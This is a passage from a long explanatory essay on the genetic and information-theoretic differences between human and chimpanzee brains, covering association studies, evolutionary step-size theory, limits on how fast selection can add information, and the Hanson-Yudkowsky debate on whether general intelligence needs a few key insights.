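Growth of the cortex could by itself change the wiring a good deal. Signalling centres at the edges of the embryonic cortex release molecules that determine which area nearby cells will form. Suppose a strip of cortex 10 millimetres long has a centre at each end, and each centre's signals reach 4 millimetres. That leaves 2 millimetres in the middle beyond their reach. If the strip grows to 15 millimetres and the signals reach no further, the middle grows to 7 millimetres. Making the strip 1.5 times as long has made the middle 3.5 times as long. Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed in 2013 that association cortex expanded in this way and, beyond the reach of the local signals, formed new kinds of connections. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux list this "untethering" among the possible mechanisms.

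Variation among living people supports part of this account. In 2018, Paul Reardon, Armin Raznahan and colleagues found that people with larger brains have disproportionately large association areas. Presumably, these people don't each have a separate set of mutations for association cortex. If the same relationship holds between species, the mutations that enlarged the brain could also have produced much of the new wiring, so the number of changes needed could be small.

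Changes in synapse genes suggest that wiring changed separately from brain growth. Jorstad and colleagues found that genes for ephrins, which are cell-surface proteins, had changed in one class of inhibitory neuron, and that genes for the matching receptors had changed in the deep-layer excitatory neurons those cells connect to. Brain growth does not obviously explain such specific changes in connected cells. *SRGAP2C* shows more directly that a human-specific gene can alter synapses without first enlarging the brain. The speech of people with *ASPM* mutations, who have a small cortex, also suggests that some of what language needs from the cortex does not depend on its size.

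Both kinds of change probably occurred, but how much each contributed is unknown. Brain scans of people with *ASPM* mutations, which reduce the size of the cortex, could help to separate them. If the arcuate fasciculus in these people reaches as far into the temporal lobe as it does in other people, and is as thick relative to brain size, then a full-sized cortex is not needed to build it. If it looks like a chimpanzee's, brain size probably explains much of the difference between the species in this tract. The second result would be harder to interpret, because the mutation might also disturb wiring in ways unrelated to size.

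Comparisons across more apes would provide another test. Researchers could plot the strength of a connection against brain size in gibbons, orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos, then extend the trend to a brain of human size. A human value close to the line would favour brain size alone as the explanation, and one far above it would favour a separate change in wiring. Much of the existing work compares humans only with chimpanzees and macaques. A straight line always fits two points exactly, so researchers can't use those data to judge how far a species normally falls from the trend.

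## A few large changes or many small ones: the genetic evidence

Comparisons of cells and wiring show how human and chimpanzee brains differ, but not how many mutations caused the differences. Geneticists can study this question in living people, whose cognitive abilities vary, and in animal populations that have diverged but can still interbreed. They can also test many DNA changes at once. Most of this evidence favours many small changes, though it explains differences among people better than differences between species.

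### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people with one of their traits, such as height or a test score. At each of several million positions where people commonly differ, researchers count how many copies of a given variant each person has, which can be zero, one or two. They test whether the trait rises or falls with that number. The change in the trait per copy is the variant's effect size. Because so many tests would produce many apparent associations by chance alone, researchers accept only those that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests.

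If a variant has frequency *p* and each copy shifts a trait by *a* standard deviations, it accounts for 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² of the trait's variance, a measure of how much people differ in that trait. A study has about an even chance of detecting the variant when that share multiplied by the number of people studied reaches 30. A variant at 50 per cent frequency that shifts a trait by 0.01 standard deviations per copy accounts for 0.005 per cent of the variance, so a study needs about 600,000 people to have an even chance of detecting it.

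### From false positives to 3,952 variants

Early searches for genes that affect intelligence were far smaller, and most of them tested genes researchers already suspected. In 2012, Christopher Chabris, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues retested 12 of the reported variants in almost 10,000 people. One of their 32 tests was significant at the usual 5% threshold, about as many as would be expected by chance.

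In 2011, Gail Davies, Ian Deary and colleagues searched the whole genome in about 3,500 adults but could not confirm any variant linked to cognitive test scores. A study of that size has an even chance of detecting a variant that explains about 0.85 per cent of the variance, so common variants with much larger effects probably don't exist. But people with more similar DNA had more similar scores, and from this the team estimated that common variants together explained 40 to 50 per cent of the variation. Later estimates are closer to 20 or 25 per cent.

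Researchers then turned to years of schooling, a cruder measure that many health studies record. *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared the successive studies using uniform methods. The last column of the table refers to a polygenic score, which adds up a person's variants weighted by their effect sizes, including many variants too weak to pass the threshold.

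| Year | People | Variants found | Variance in schooling explained by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

All the effects are small. One copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and for 90 per cent of the variants the figure is between 0.9 and 3.5 weeks. If the standard deviation of schooling is about four years, 1.4 weeks is about 0.007 standard deviations.

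Studies of test scores are smaller but show the same pattern. In 2018, Jeanne Savage, Danielle Posthuma and colleagues found 205 genomic regions associated with intelligence in 269,867 people, and their polygenic score explained up to 5.2 per cent of the variance in intelligence. That year's schooling study, *Gene discovery and polygenic prediction from a genome-wide association study*, also analysed schooling and cognitive traits jointly, which raised the variance explained in test performance to 7 to 10 per cent.

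Most of these participants had European ancestry. *西湖大学最新研究发现：“读书天赋”与33个遗传变异位点相关* (刘, 2026) reports on the largest East Asian study of schooling, which found 33 variants in 448,558 people. The genetic correlation between East Asians and Europeans was 0.77, where 1 would mean that variants had the same relative effects in both groups. A variant's apparent effect therefore depends partly on the population, even within one species.

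### Comparing children of the same parents

A genetic variant can be associated with longer schooling without acting on the child's brain. Parents who carry it may provide a different home environment, or it may be more common in regions with better schools. People also tend to choose partners with similar education, so separate variants associated with education tend to occur together.

Family data can remove most of these effects. A child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so once researchers account for the parents' scores, the remaining variation in children's scores is random. Okbay and colleagues studied about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with both parents genotyped, and found that controlling for the parents' scores roughly halved the schooling score's effect. Explained variance depends on the square of the effect, so it falls from 13.3 per cent to about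 3 per cent. The effect of the cognitive performance score shrank much less, so that score is a better guide to variants that act on the brain.

A newer study of 500,000 sibling pairs could have tested this further, but it left out schooling and cognitive ability. Turkheimer (2026), in *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, blames the omission on restrictions that probably came from 23andMe, which supplied the data, and calls the restrictions foolish.

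### Why so many variants?

The simplest explanation is that thousands of genes are active in the brain, and small changes in any of them can have small effects on cognition. In 2019, Luke O'Connor, Alkes Price and colleagues argued that this explanation is incomplete, because natural selection makes traits look more polygenic than their underlying biology is.

Suppose that mutations in ten critical genes each shift a trait by 0.5 standard deviations, while mutations in 1,000 lesser genes each shift it by 0.01. If all these mutations were equally common, the ten critical genes would account for 96 per cent of the genetic variance. But large shifts are often harmful, so selection removes the mutations that cause them or keeps them rare. If the mutations in the critical genes each had a frequency of one in 10,000 and the others were at 50 per cent, the critical genes would account for only 1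 per cent of the variance. An association study would then find the lesser genes but miss the ten with the largest effects.

O'Connor's team called this effect flattening. They found that, across 33 traits, genetic variance was spread about four times more evenly across common variants than across less common ones. They inferred that most complex traits would be far less polygenic without selection.

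Other work supports the premise. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits* reports that selection tends to eliminate mutations with larger effects on fitness or keep them rare. Its typical estimate is that a variant at 1 per cent frequency has about 2.6 times the effect of one at 50 per cent. Koch and Sunyaev (2021), in *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, add that much of this selection acts through a variant's effects on other traits. A variant that raised intelligence could therefore stay rare because it harmed another trait.

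Rare mutations have measurable effects on cognition. *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of thousands of British children in which rare damaging mutations were associated with lower IQ. This association weakened between the ages of 4 and 16, while the association between common variants and IQ grew stronger.

Because of flattening, the thousands of small genetic effects seen today are not reliable evidence that human cognition evolved through thousands of small steps. But if damage to a gene has a large effect, it does not necessarily follow that changing the gene could produce a large improvement, as the case of *ASPM* showed.

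### Ten standard deviations from 1,000 variants

Hsu (2014) argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that many small genetic effects can add up to an enormous difference in intelligence.

Suppose 10,000 variants affect a trait, each at 50 per cent frequency and each adding 0.01 standard deviations per copy. Each variant accounts for 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.00005 of the trait's variance, so together they account for half. People have an average of one copy of each variant. If selection fixed 1,000 of them, everyone would have two copies of those, and the population's mean would rise by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 standard deviations. Fixing all 10,000 would raise it by 100 standard deviations.

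People vary so little by comparison because the effects of their genetic variants mostly cancel out. Nobody has the helpful version at nearly every position, just as nobody tosses 10,000 heads in a row.

Hsu estimated the figure of 10,000 variants by comparing pairs of people. If a trait depends on *N* variants whose rarer versions have frequency *p* and lower the trait, one standard deviation corresponds to about √(*pN*) variants. Hsu's data gave roughly 40 variants per standard deviation, which implies that *N* is between 8,000 and 16,000 if *p* is between 0.1 and 0.2. But the method's random error was 50 to 100 variants, larger than the signal, so the result is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a measurement.

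The figure of 100 standard deviations also depends on how common the variants are. If the unhelpful versions have a frequency of 10 per cent, an average person has about 1,000 of them out of 10,000, and one standard deviation is about 32. Removing them all would then gain about 30 standard deviations. That is still far outside the human range, but breeders have produced differences of this size. Hsu cites a maize experiment lasting more than 100 generations, in which the high-oil and low-oil strains came to differ by 32 standard deviations of the original population.

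### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The example assumes that genetic effects add, and among living people they nearly do. Okbay and colleagues searched 2.6 million people for common variants whose second copy has a different effect from the first, and found none. Even together, such differences explained a share of the variance indistinguishable from zero.

Hsu argues that this need not mean the biology is simple. If two interacting variants each have a frequency of 1 per cent, only about one genome copy in 10,000 has both, so their interaction adds almost nothing to the differences between people. Hsu describes organisms as linear combinations of nonlinear "gadgets", with people differing mainly in how the gadgets combine. Humans and chimpanzees may differ in the gadgets themselves. Hsu expects such changes to take much longer to evolve, but the two lineages have been evolving separately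 for six million years.

There is also no shared scale for comparing human and chimpanzee cognition. IQ tests rank people against other people, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Ten standard deviations below the human average would be an IQ of −50, which doesn't correspond to any level of ability. Chimpanzees also beat small children at some tasks and fail completely at others, so one number can't describe the gap.

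Brain volume can be measured on a common scale, but the estimated number of mutations still depends on the model. The average human braincase is 925 millilitres larger than a chimpanzee's. If the standard deviation among people is about 10 per cent of the average, the gap is seven standard deviations. A newly fixed mutation goes from no copies to two, so if each copy adds 0.01 standard deviations, the mutation adds 0.02 and the gap would take about 350 mutations. If effects multiply rather than add, the gap is 12 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale and would take about 600. Both calculations assume that each mutation has a small effect, so they cannot test whether the effects were small. If the effect of the HARE5 mutation in mice carried over to humans, a few mutations like it would reduce both figures considerably.

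Association studies cannot check that assumption, because they cannot detect fixed changes. When everyone has a variant, its frequency *p* is 1 and it explains no variance, however large its effect. These studies therefore mostly miss duplicated genes such as *ARHGAP11B*, which are among the best candidates for large effects.

### What crosses between populations reveal

Geneticists can measure the effects of fixed differences between two populations that still interbreed. They cross the populations, breed the offspring with one another, and see which stretches of DNA are associated with a trait in the grandchildren, who each inherit a different mixture of the two populations' DNA.

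Three-spined sticklebacks are small fish whose marine ancestors colonised many lakes and streams after the last ice age. In crosses between marine and freshwater fish, the region around one gene, *Eda*, explained more than three-quarters of the variation in the number of armour plates. Another gene, *Pitx1*, has a large effect on the pelvis, and the freshwater fish with a reduced pelvis have lost one of the gene's enhancers. But in 2014, Craig Miller, David Kingsley and colleagues found more than 100 regions of the genome that influence other parts of the skeleton, such as teeth, jaws and vertebrae. Many of these regions had modest effects.

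Crosses detect large effects more easily than small ones. Studies with a few hundred fish miss small effects and tend to overestimate the effects they find, and one region can contain several mutations. Researchers also studied the dramatic traits, such as armour, first.

The history of selection affects whether a trait changes through a few large mutations or many small ones. In dogs, a handful of variants explain about half of the size differences between breeds, whereas geneticists have found more than 12,000 variants associated with human height. Mutations with large effects could spread in dogs because breeders favoured unusual animals and protected them from the harmful side effects. Selection against such mutations was probably stronger in early humans, though nobody knows by how much.

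### Fisher's and Orr's theory of step sizes

In 1930, the statistician Ronald Fisher asked how large a useful mutation is likely to be. In his model, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each of its *n* traits, and fitness is highest at one point, the optimum, a distance *z* away. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction and helps only if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

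A tiny step has an even chance of helping, but a large one usually overshoots or disturbs other traits. When *n* is large, the chance of improvement is 1 − Φ(*x*), where *x* = *r*√*n*/(2*z*) and Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. More complex organisms, which have a larger *n*, therefore need smaller steps to have the same chance of improvement.

Fisher concluded that adaptation relies on very small mutations. In 1983, Motoo Kimura pointed out that the smallest beneficial mutations are the most likely to disappear by chance. A mutation's probability of spreading is roughly proportional to its benefit, so the third column shows the mutation's size multiplied by the probability that it helps.

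| Scaled size *x* | Chance that the mutation helps | Size × chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.05 |

In Fisher's geometric model, medium-sized mutations are the most likely to contribute to adaptation. In 1998, Allen Orr extended the model from a single mutation to the whole series that takes a population to its optimum. Early steps tend to be large and later ones smaller, because less distance remains. Orr found that the step sizes approximately follow an exponential distribution, with a few large steps and many small ones.

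In an exponential distribution, 14 per cent of steps are more than twice the average size, and they cover 41 per cent of the total distance. But Orr's result is compatible with both a few large changes and many small ones, because the theory does not predict how many steps there are. With ten steps, the largest covers 29 per cent of the distance on average, and with 1,000 it covers less than 1 per cent.

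The model also assumes that the best point stays fixed and that populations adapt only through new mutations. Human brains grew over more than two million years, perhaps because each gain in culture or cooperation made further growth advantageous. If the best point moved slowly, populations would have stayed close to it, and large mutations would usually have overshot it. Selection could also have acted on the many variants of small effect already in the population.

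### Thousands of altered switches in the skeleton

The largest direct counts of regulatory changes come from the skeleton. In *Massively parallel functional screen identifies thousands of regulatory differences*, Okamoto, Coveney and colleagues (2025) used a reporter assay to compare human and chimpanzee versions of 70,000 DNA elements from the developing skeleton below the skull. They found that 30,736 elements were active, and 11,542 of these differed in activity between the two versions. Human accelerated regions (HARs) were no more likely to differ than other elements. The team concluded that the human skeleton evolved through changes spread over thousands of elements.

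A larger atlas followed in *Nature* in 2026. According to China's Science and Technology Daily, the researchers compared the genomes of more than 15,000 people and 139 great apes and found about 5.7 million changes specific to the human line. *The gene-regulatory evolution of the human skeleton* (Yan, Mishol and colleagues, 2026) tested the 561,410 of those changes in promoters (the DNA where a cell starts reading a gene) and enhancers. In cartilage cells, 15,077 of them (about one in 37) altered activity.

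Some of these changes seem to have worked together. In fused human and ape cells, many genes for making glycosaminoglycans, molecules that help cartilage hold water, were less active on the human chromosomes. Human joints contain only a quarter to a third as much of these molecules as other apes' joints. Researchers found signs of selection on this shift.

Some of the atlas's 15,077 changes may not have shaped the skeleton, since a reporter assay also detects differences too slight to affect a bone. Even a trait with thousands of altered switches may have evolved through a few main steps in development. Senevirathne, Fernandopulle and colleagues (2025) argue in *The evolution of hominin bipedalism in two steps* that the upper part of the human pelvis first began to grow in a different direction, and that the pelvis's cartilage later began to turn into bone in different places and at different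 times. Each step could have required one mutation or many.

The team behind the atlas plans to apply its method to brain cells, according to McGill University. Experiments that disrupt DNA in its normal place support more cautious estimates than reporter assays do. In one cited by Song and colleagues, deleting HARs one at a time affected the growth of neural stem cells in 15 of 409 cases. At that rate, about 116 of the 3,171 HARs would affect this process. The true number could be higher, since backup enhancers could hide the effects of some deletions, but deleting a HAR is also a bigger change than replacing its human version with an ape one.

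### Selection over the past 10,000 years

Ancient DNA lets geneticists track selection over time instead of inferring it from living people. They measure a variant's frequency across thousands of dated skeletons and look for a steadier rise or fall than chance and migration would produce. Song and colleagues describe a scan of more than 10,000 ancient genomes that found 347 places in the genome with evidence of selection in Europe over the past 10,000 years.

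Selection acted strongly on some individual variants that affect immunity, but not on individual variants linked to cognition. As a group, however, variants associated with higher cognitive performance became more common, and variants that raise the risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder became rarer. Small shifts like these can add up. If 1,000 variants each add 0.01 standard deviations to a trait per copy, and each becomes 5 percentage points more common, the trait's mean rises by 1,000 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1 standard deviation.

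The scan is evidence that selection can act at once on many variants with small effects on cognition. It is weaker evidence that Europeans became better at thinking, because the effect sizes come from living people and may partly reflect family background or ancestry. The scan also covered only one part of the world and ten thousand years, less than 0.2 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

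### Still an open question

Song and colleagues expect many adaptive changes to have small effects, but their 2026 review says that researchers still need a method for determining whether a given human trait evolved through a few large changes or many small ones. They suggest that fused human–chimpanzee stem cells might eventually provide one. If researchers could make the two species' chromosomes exchange pieces, each resulting cell line would have a different mixture of human and chimpanzee DNA. They could then compare many such lines, much as in a stickleback cross, to measure the effects of fixed differences directly, at least for traits that cells show in a dish, such as how fast progenitors divide.

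## How much information separates the two brains

Counting changes gives one swapped base and one duplicated gene the same weight. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The description length of a genome, a brain or a difference between species is the number of bits needed to specify it.

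Each base is one of four possibilities, so specifying it takes two bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, or 6.2 billion bits, which is 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the capacity of an old compact disc. The figure is an upper limit, because much of the sequence is repetitive and most of it probably has no effect on the body.

### Too small to list the synapses

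In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses. Identifying each synapse's target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the lower estimate in *Lost in translation*, the list would be 16,000 times too long.

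A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a very small nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A list of those connections would take about 7 kilobytes, and the worm's genome can hold 25 megabytes.

In larger animals, the genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram of the brain. Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A mammal's genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain. These rules can be short even when the network is large. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Other rules match molecules on the surface of one neuron with those on another.

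Such rules can encode complicated behaviour. Zador cites deer mice, which dig burrows like those of their biological parents even when foster mothers of another species raise them. In other cases the genes supply a framework and experience fills it in. Young rats start forming a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

### A small network that builds a large one

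In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues used artificial neural networks to test whether a short genome could specify a brain that works from the start. These networks are programs made of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A large network stood for the brain, and a much smaller one stood for the genome. Each unit of the large network had a binary label, and the small network used the labels of two units to produce the weight of the connection between them.

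The team trained the pair in repeated rounds:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task, starting from random weights in the first round.
2. Train the small network to predict the large network's weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with these predictions and begin the next round.

After 500 rounds on handwritten digits, the team tested the large network with the predicted weights and no further training. The table compares such "newborn" networks with networks fully trained from random weights. An untrained network with random weights gets about 10 per cent right on both tasks.

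| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the predicted weights for the digit task, the score at birth fell to chance. The small network had therefore encoded which connections should be strong, not just the overall spread of strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well at birth as a trained one.

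Compression gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster afterwards, and it did not always help with a new task. Networks that began with the compressed digit weights learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than networks that began with random weights. With house numbers, starting from the compressed photograph network helped as much as copying all its trained weights, although the compressed version contained only 1/92 as many values.

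The model differs importantly from evolution because what the large network learns goes back into the small one, whereas an animal's genome does not receive what its brain has learned. The compression ratios also leave out the program that expands the small network into the large one. The ratios are far below 600,000, but a real genome doesn't need to encode the whole wiring diagram if experience and chance determine much of it.

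In this model, adding neurons takes very little information. The smallest possible "genome" grows with the length of the neurons' labels, and doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label. The 6 to 7.4 billion neurons of a chimpanzee cortex need labels of 33 digits, and the 16 billion of a human cortex need 34. A few bits could therefore be enough to produce a much larger cortex wired by the same rules, but any new wiring rules would require more information.

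Later work has extended the method to other kinds of network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used a small network to generate a modular network that feeds its signals back into itself. The generated networks matched directly trained ones on two tasks, had far more compressible weights, and performed better as the tasks and modules grew. Because biological development is partly random, another version, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), specifies a range of likely values for each weight and draws the weight from it.

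In 2024, Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney proposed that the genome works like a generative model. They compared it to the compressed code in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce data to a few numbers and then reconstruct the data from them. In their analogy, evolution produces the code and development expands it into an organism. If they are right, a stretch of DNA does not correspond to a particular part of the brain, and one changed base may alter many features slightly. The analogy does not yet provide a way to calculate how many bits it takes to specify a brain.

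### Listing the human changes

Listing the changes that turned the common ancestor's genome into a human one takes much less information than writing out the whole human genome. Each single-base change can be recorded as a position and a new base. If half of the 35 million single-base differences between humans and chimpanzees arose on the human line, the list has 17.5 million changes, one every 177 bases on average. Recording the distance to the next change takes about 8.9 bits, and specifying which of the three other bases replaced the original takes 1.6 bits, so the whole list comes to about 23 megabytes.

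Specifying *n* changes in a genome of *L* bases takes about *n* × [log₂(2.718*L*/*n*) + log₂3] bits. The table applies this formula to the counts estimated earlier and to a hypothetical set of ten changes.

| Single-base changes on the human line | Number | Length of the list |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.5 million | 23 megabytes |
| Fixed | 14 million | 19 megabytes |
| Fixed and in functional DNA | 160,000 to 1.4 million | 0.35 to 2.5 megabytes |
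| Favoured by selection (rough upper estimates) | 12,500 to 40,000 | 33 to 96 kilobytes |
| Ten decisive changes | 10 | about 40 bytes |

Nearly all of the 23 megabytes describes neutral changes. Even the list of favoured changes covers the whole body, so the brain's share must be smaller. The table also leaves out larger changes such as duplications, but these can take few bits to describe. The start, end and destination of a duplicated stretch take about 95 bits in total, however long the stretch is.

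### Worden's five kilobytes

The amount of information natural selection could have added in the time available also limits the size of the difference. Selection acts through differences in survival and reproduction, so the number of offspring restricts how much information it can add. According to an essay in *Inference*, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to quantify such a limit. Yudkowsky (2007) gives a simple example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has picked one child in eight, which amounts to three bits.

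In 1995, Robert Worden used this reasoning to derive a speed limit for evolution. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to that work, explains that the limit applies to information in a species' traits, not in its DNA. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while all of another species has blue, the all-blue species has one more bit of information. Halving the spread of body weights also adds a bit. If each pair has *n* offspring on average, all traits together can gain at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is one bit for four offspring.

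In *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, Worden applied the limit to the human brain. Worden allowed 0.1 bits per generation over the 350,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, or 35,000 bits in total, and rounded this up to 5 kilobytes, about a page of text. Worden concluded that the human brain had gained size and power but little new design, and that language must have grown out of abilities apes already had, probably their social intelligence.

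The brain's share of 0.1 bits is the weakest part of this calculation. In the postscript, Worden offers a similar figure only as an illustration. If the brain instead gained half a bit per generation for 240,000 generations, the total would be 15 kilobytes. The chimpanzee line could have gained as much, so human and chimpanzee brains could differ by 30 kilobytes.

Five kilobytes is also compatible with many mutations. Specifying one base completely takes two bits, so holding 35,000 bits would take at least 17,500 bases. Worden's limit, if correct, makes it unlikely that humans evolved an elaborate language organ from nothing, but it is not evidence for a few large changes over thousands of small ones.

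### How sex weakens the limit

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result with a simple model. Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a good and a bad version that are equally common. People then have 5,000 good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population reproduces, the parents average about 5,040. Their children also average about 5,040, and because sex reshuffles the parents' DNA, the children differ enough for selection to act again.

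The gain per generation is roughly proportional to √*G*, where *G* is the number of sites. For 100 million sites, it would be several thousand good versions, whereas mutation without sex would supply about one.

At first, the count of good versions greatly overstates the information gained. After one generation in the example, each site has the good version 50.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. A shift of *d* from an even chance is worth about 2*d*²/ln 2 bits, so all 10,000 sites together have gained less than half a bit. But the information grows with the square of the shift. After ten generations, it comes to roughly 30 bits, three times what a limit of one bit per generation allows, so MacKay's model does break the limit.

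Worden replied that MacKay's model was absurdly unrealistic because it adds up the effects of separate sites. In a chain of chemical reactions, for instance, the effects of the enzymes multiply. But MacKay's model needs only a ranking of individuals, and adding the logarithms of the effects produces the same ranking as multiplying the effects, so multiplication alone does not show that the limit holds.

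Worden's objection is stronger for a structure that is useless until all its parts are in place, but among living people, the effects of common genetic variants on schooling are nearly additive. MacKay's model therefore fits selection on many existing variants better than it fits the origin of a complex new circuit.

The rate in one of Worden's own examples also depends on whether the stages need one another. A 40-bit innovation evolves in ten successive stages that each take 130 generations to spread, for a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. If every stage is useful without the others, a sexual population could spread all ten at the same time, and the rate would be 0.3 bits per generation.

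### Twenty-five megabytes, and a much looser bound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the one-bit limit to estimate how much information selection can protect from new mutations. Copying errors affect about one base in 100 million per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death, and inferred that selection could maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes, in a mammal's genome.

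Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument and got a different answer, and an addendum to the post advises readers not to cite the calculation. According to LessWrong's summary of the discussion, the calculation was wrong because individuals that fail to reproduce tend to have more harmful mutations than average, so one death can remove several. With random mating and perfect selection, the amount of genetic information that selection can protect is proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would be enough to cover the entire genome.

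Estimates of functional DNA also seem hard to reconcile with the 25-megabyte figure. If 5 to 10 per cent of the genome is functional, it contains 155 to 310 million functional bases. Even a correct ceiling for the whole genome would not measure how much two species differ.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) give the most general treatment in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They define information as how much selection changes the outcomes of evolution from what chance and mutation alone would produce. They prove that a population can gain at most *kNC* bits per generation, where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies, and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents.

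The factor *N* makes this bound far looser than Worden's. Selection strong enough to make a variant take over in one generation gains only one bit per unit of selection cost, as the older limits implied. Much of that cost goes into making the variant spread quickly, which adds no information about the final outcome. Weak selection slightly changes the odds over many generations and can gain up to *N* bits for the same cost. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each of 1,000 sites held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they specified a trait with 88 bits.

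For a population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over 240,000 generations that adds up to 18 megabytes, about 3,600 times Worden's figure. Hledík and colleagues think real populations are unlikely to have come close to the bound, because some selection is strong and changing conditions can reverse earlier gains.

The limits on selection thus allow anything from a few kilobytes to many megabytes of information. Ancient-DNA evidence that selection shifted many weak variants at once gives reason to doubt the low end of that range, but nobody has measured how many bits the human brain gained.

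### What a short change can do

The information in DNA can specify a brain only with a cell to read it. The egg supplies the machinery that copies, packages and reads DNA, and the 775 megabytes do not include that machinery. Comparing humans with chimpanzees largely avoids this problem because the two species' cells read DNA in much the same way, as the tests of HARs in both species' cells suggested.

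The number of bits is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. The four human changes in HARE5 take about 16 bytes to list but increase the division of neural progenitors, while millions of neutral changes have no effect. Worden accepts a related exception to the speed limit. If a mole's genome kept the instructions for an eye but a single gene switched them off, its descendants could regain the eye within a few generations.

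In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly argued that a few bits chosen by selection can give a function to many others that arose by copying or chance. In *ARHGAP11B*, for example, a single base change gave a long copied stretch of DNA its new role.

This leverage weakens Worden's case against a sudden origin of language. In 2014, Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues proposed that language arose within the past 200,000 years in a single rapid event that gave humans "merge", an operation that combines two elements, such as words, into a larger unit.

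Worden assumed that merge would need at least 24 bits of new design, and calculated that such a change had about one chance in 2,000 of arising in a population of roughly 8,000. If that was the chance in each generation, the change would have arisen about four times in 200,000 years. Worden also thought that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for such an important ability, but a small change to existing circuits might be enough. These points weaken Worden's argument but don't show that a mutation produced merge, and geneticists have not found one that did.

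*No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that Worden ignores cultural inheritance. A comparison of adult minds has to include culture, even though a limit on genetic information can leave it out. In 2019, Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated that an English speaker learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language, mostly the meanings of words. That is 300 times Worden's 5 kilobytes, and none of it has to be in the genome. But chimpanzees raised among people hear the same language and do not learn to hold a conversation, so the genetic difference still has to account for a child's ability to learn it.

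## What the count implies about a secret sauce for intelligence, 2008 to 2026

People who forecast AI also care about how much evolution had to add before a child could learn language. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly machines might overtake humans, in blog posts now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson later said they mainly disagreed about how many key insights a capable general AI needs and how unevenly the gains are spread among those insights.

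The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* distinguishes a secret sauce, which is a big breakthrough that completes a general intelligence, from a "missing gear", which is a minor design change that completes one because everything else is already in place. A quick step from ape to human would be consistent with either.

### The argument from a short time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a detailed version of the evolutionary argument. It has three premises and a conclusion:

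1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently, so evolution had little time.
2. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with little new machinery.
3. Humans nevertheless became far more capable.
4. The step from ape to human intelligence therefore needed no long list of new parts.

Time limits what selection can produce. A mutation that increases the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With a 3 per cent advantage and a population of 500,000, that is about 875 generations. If each mutation helped only once the previous one was common, about 270 could have spread one after another in the 240,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. With a 1 per cent advantage, the number falls to about 90.

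Mutations that help independently of one another can spread at the same time, so the limit applies to the longest chain of dependent changes rather than the total number, a distinction Yudkowsky also draws. Six million years is long enough for thousands of separate adjustments, but too short for a long series of new mechanisms that each depend on the one before. The argument can therefore hold even if selection favoured thousands of changes on the human line.

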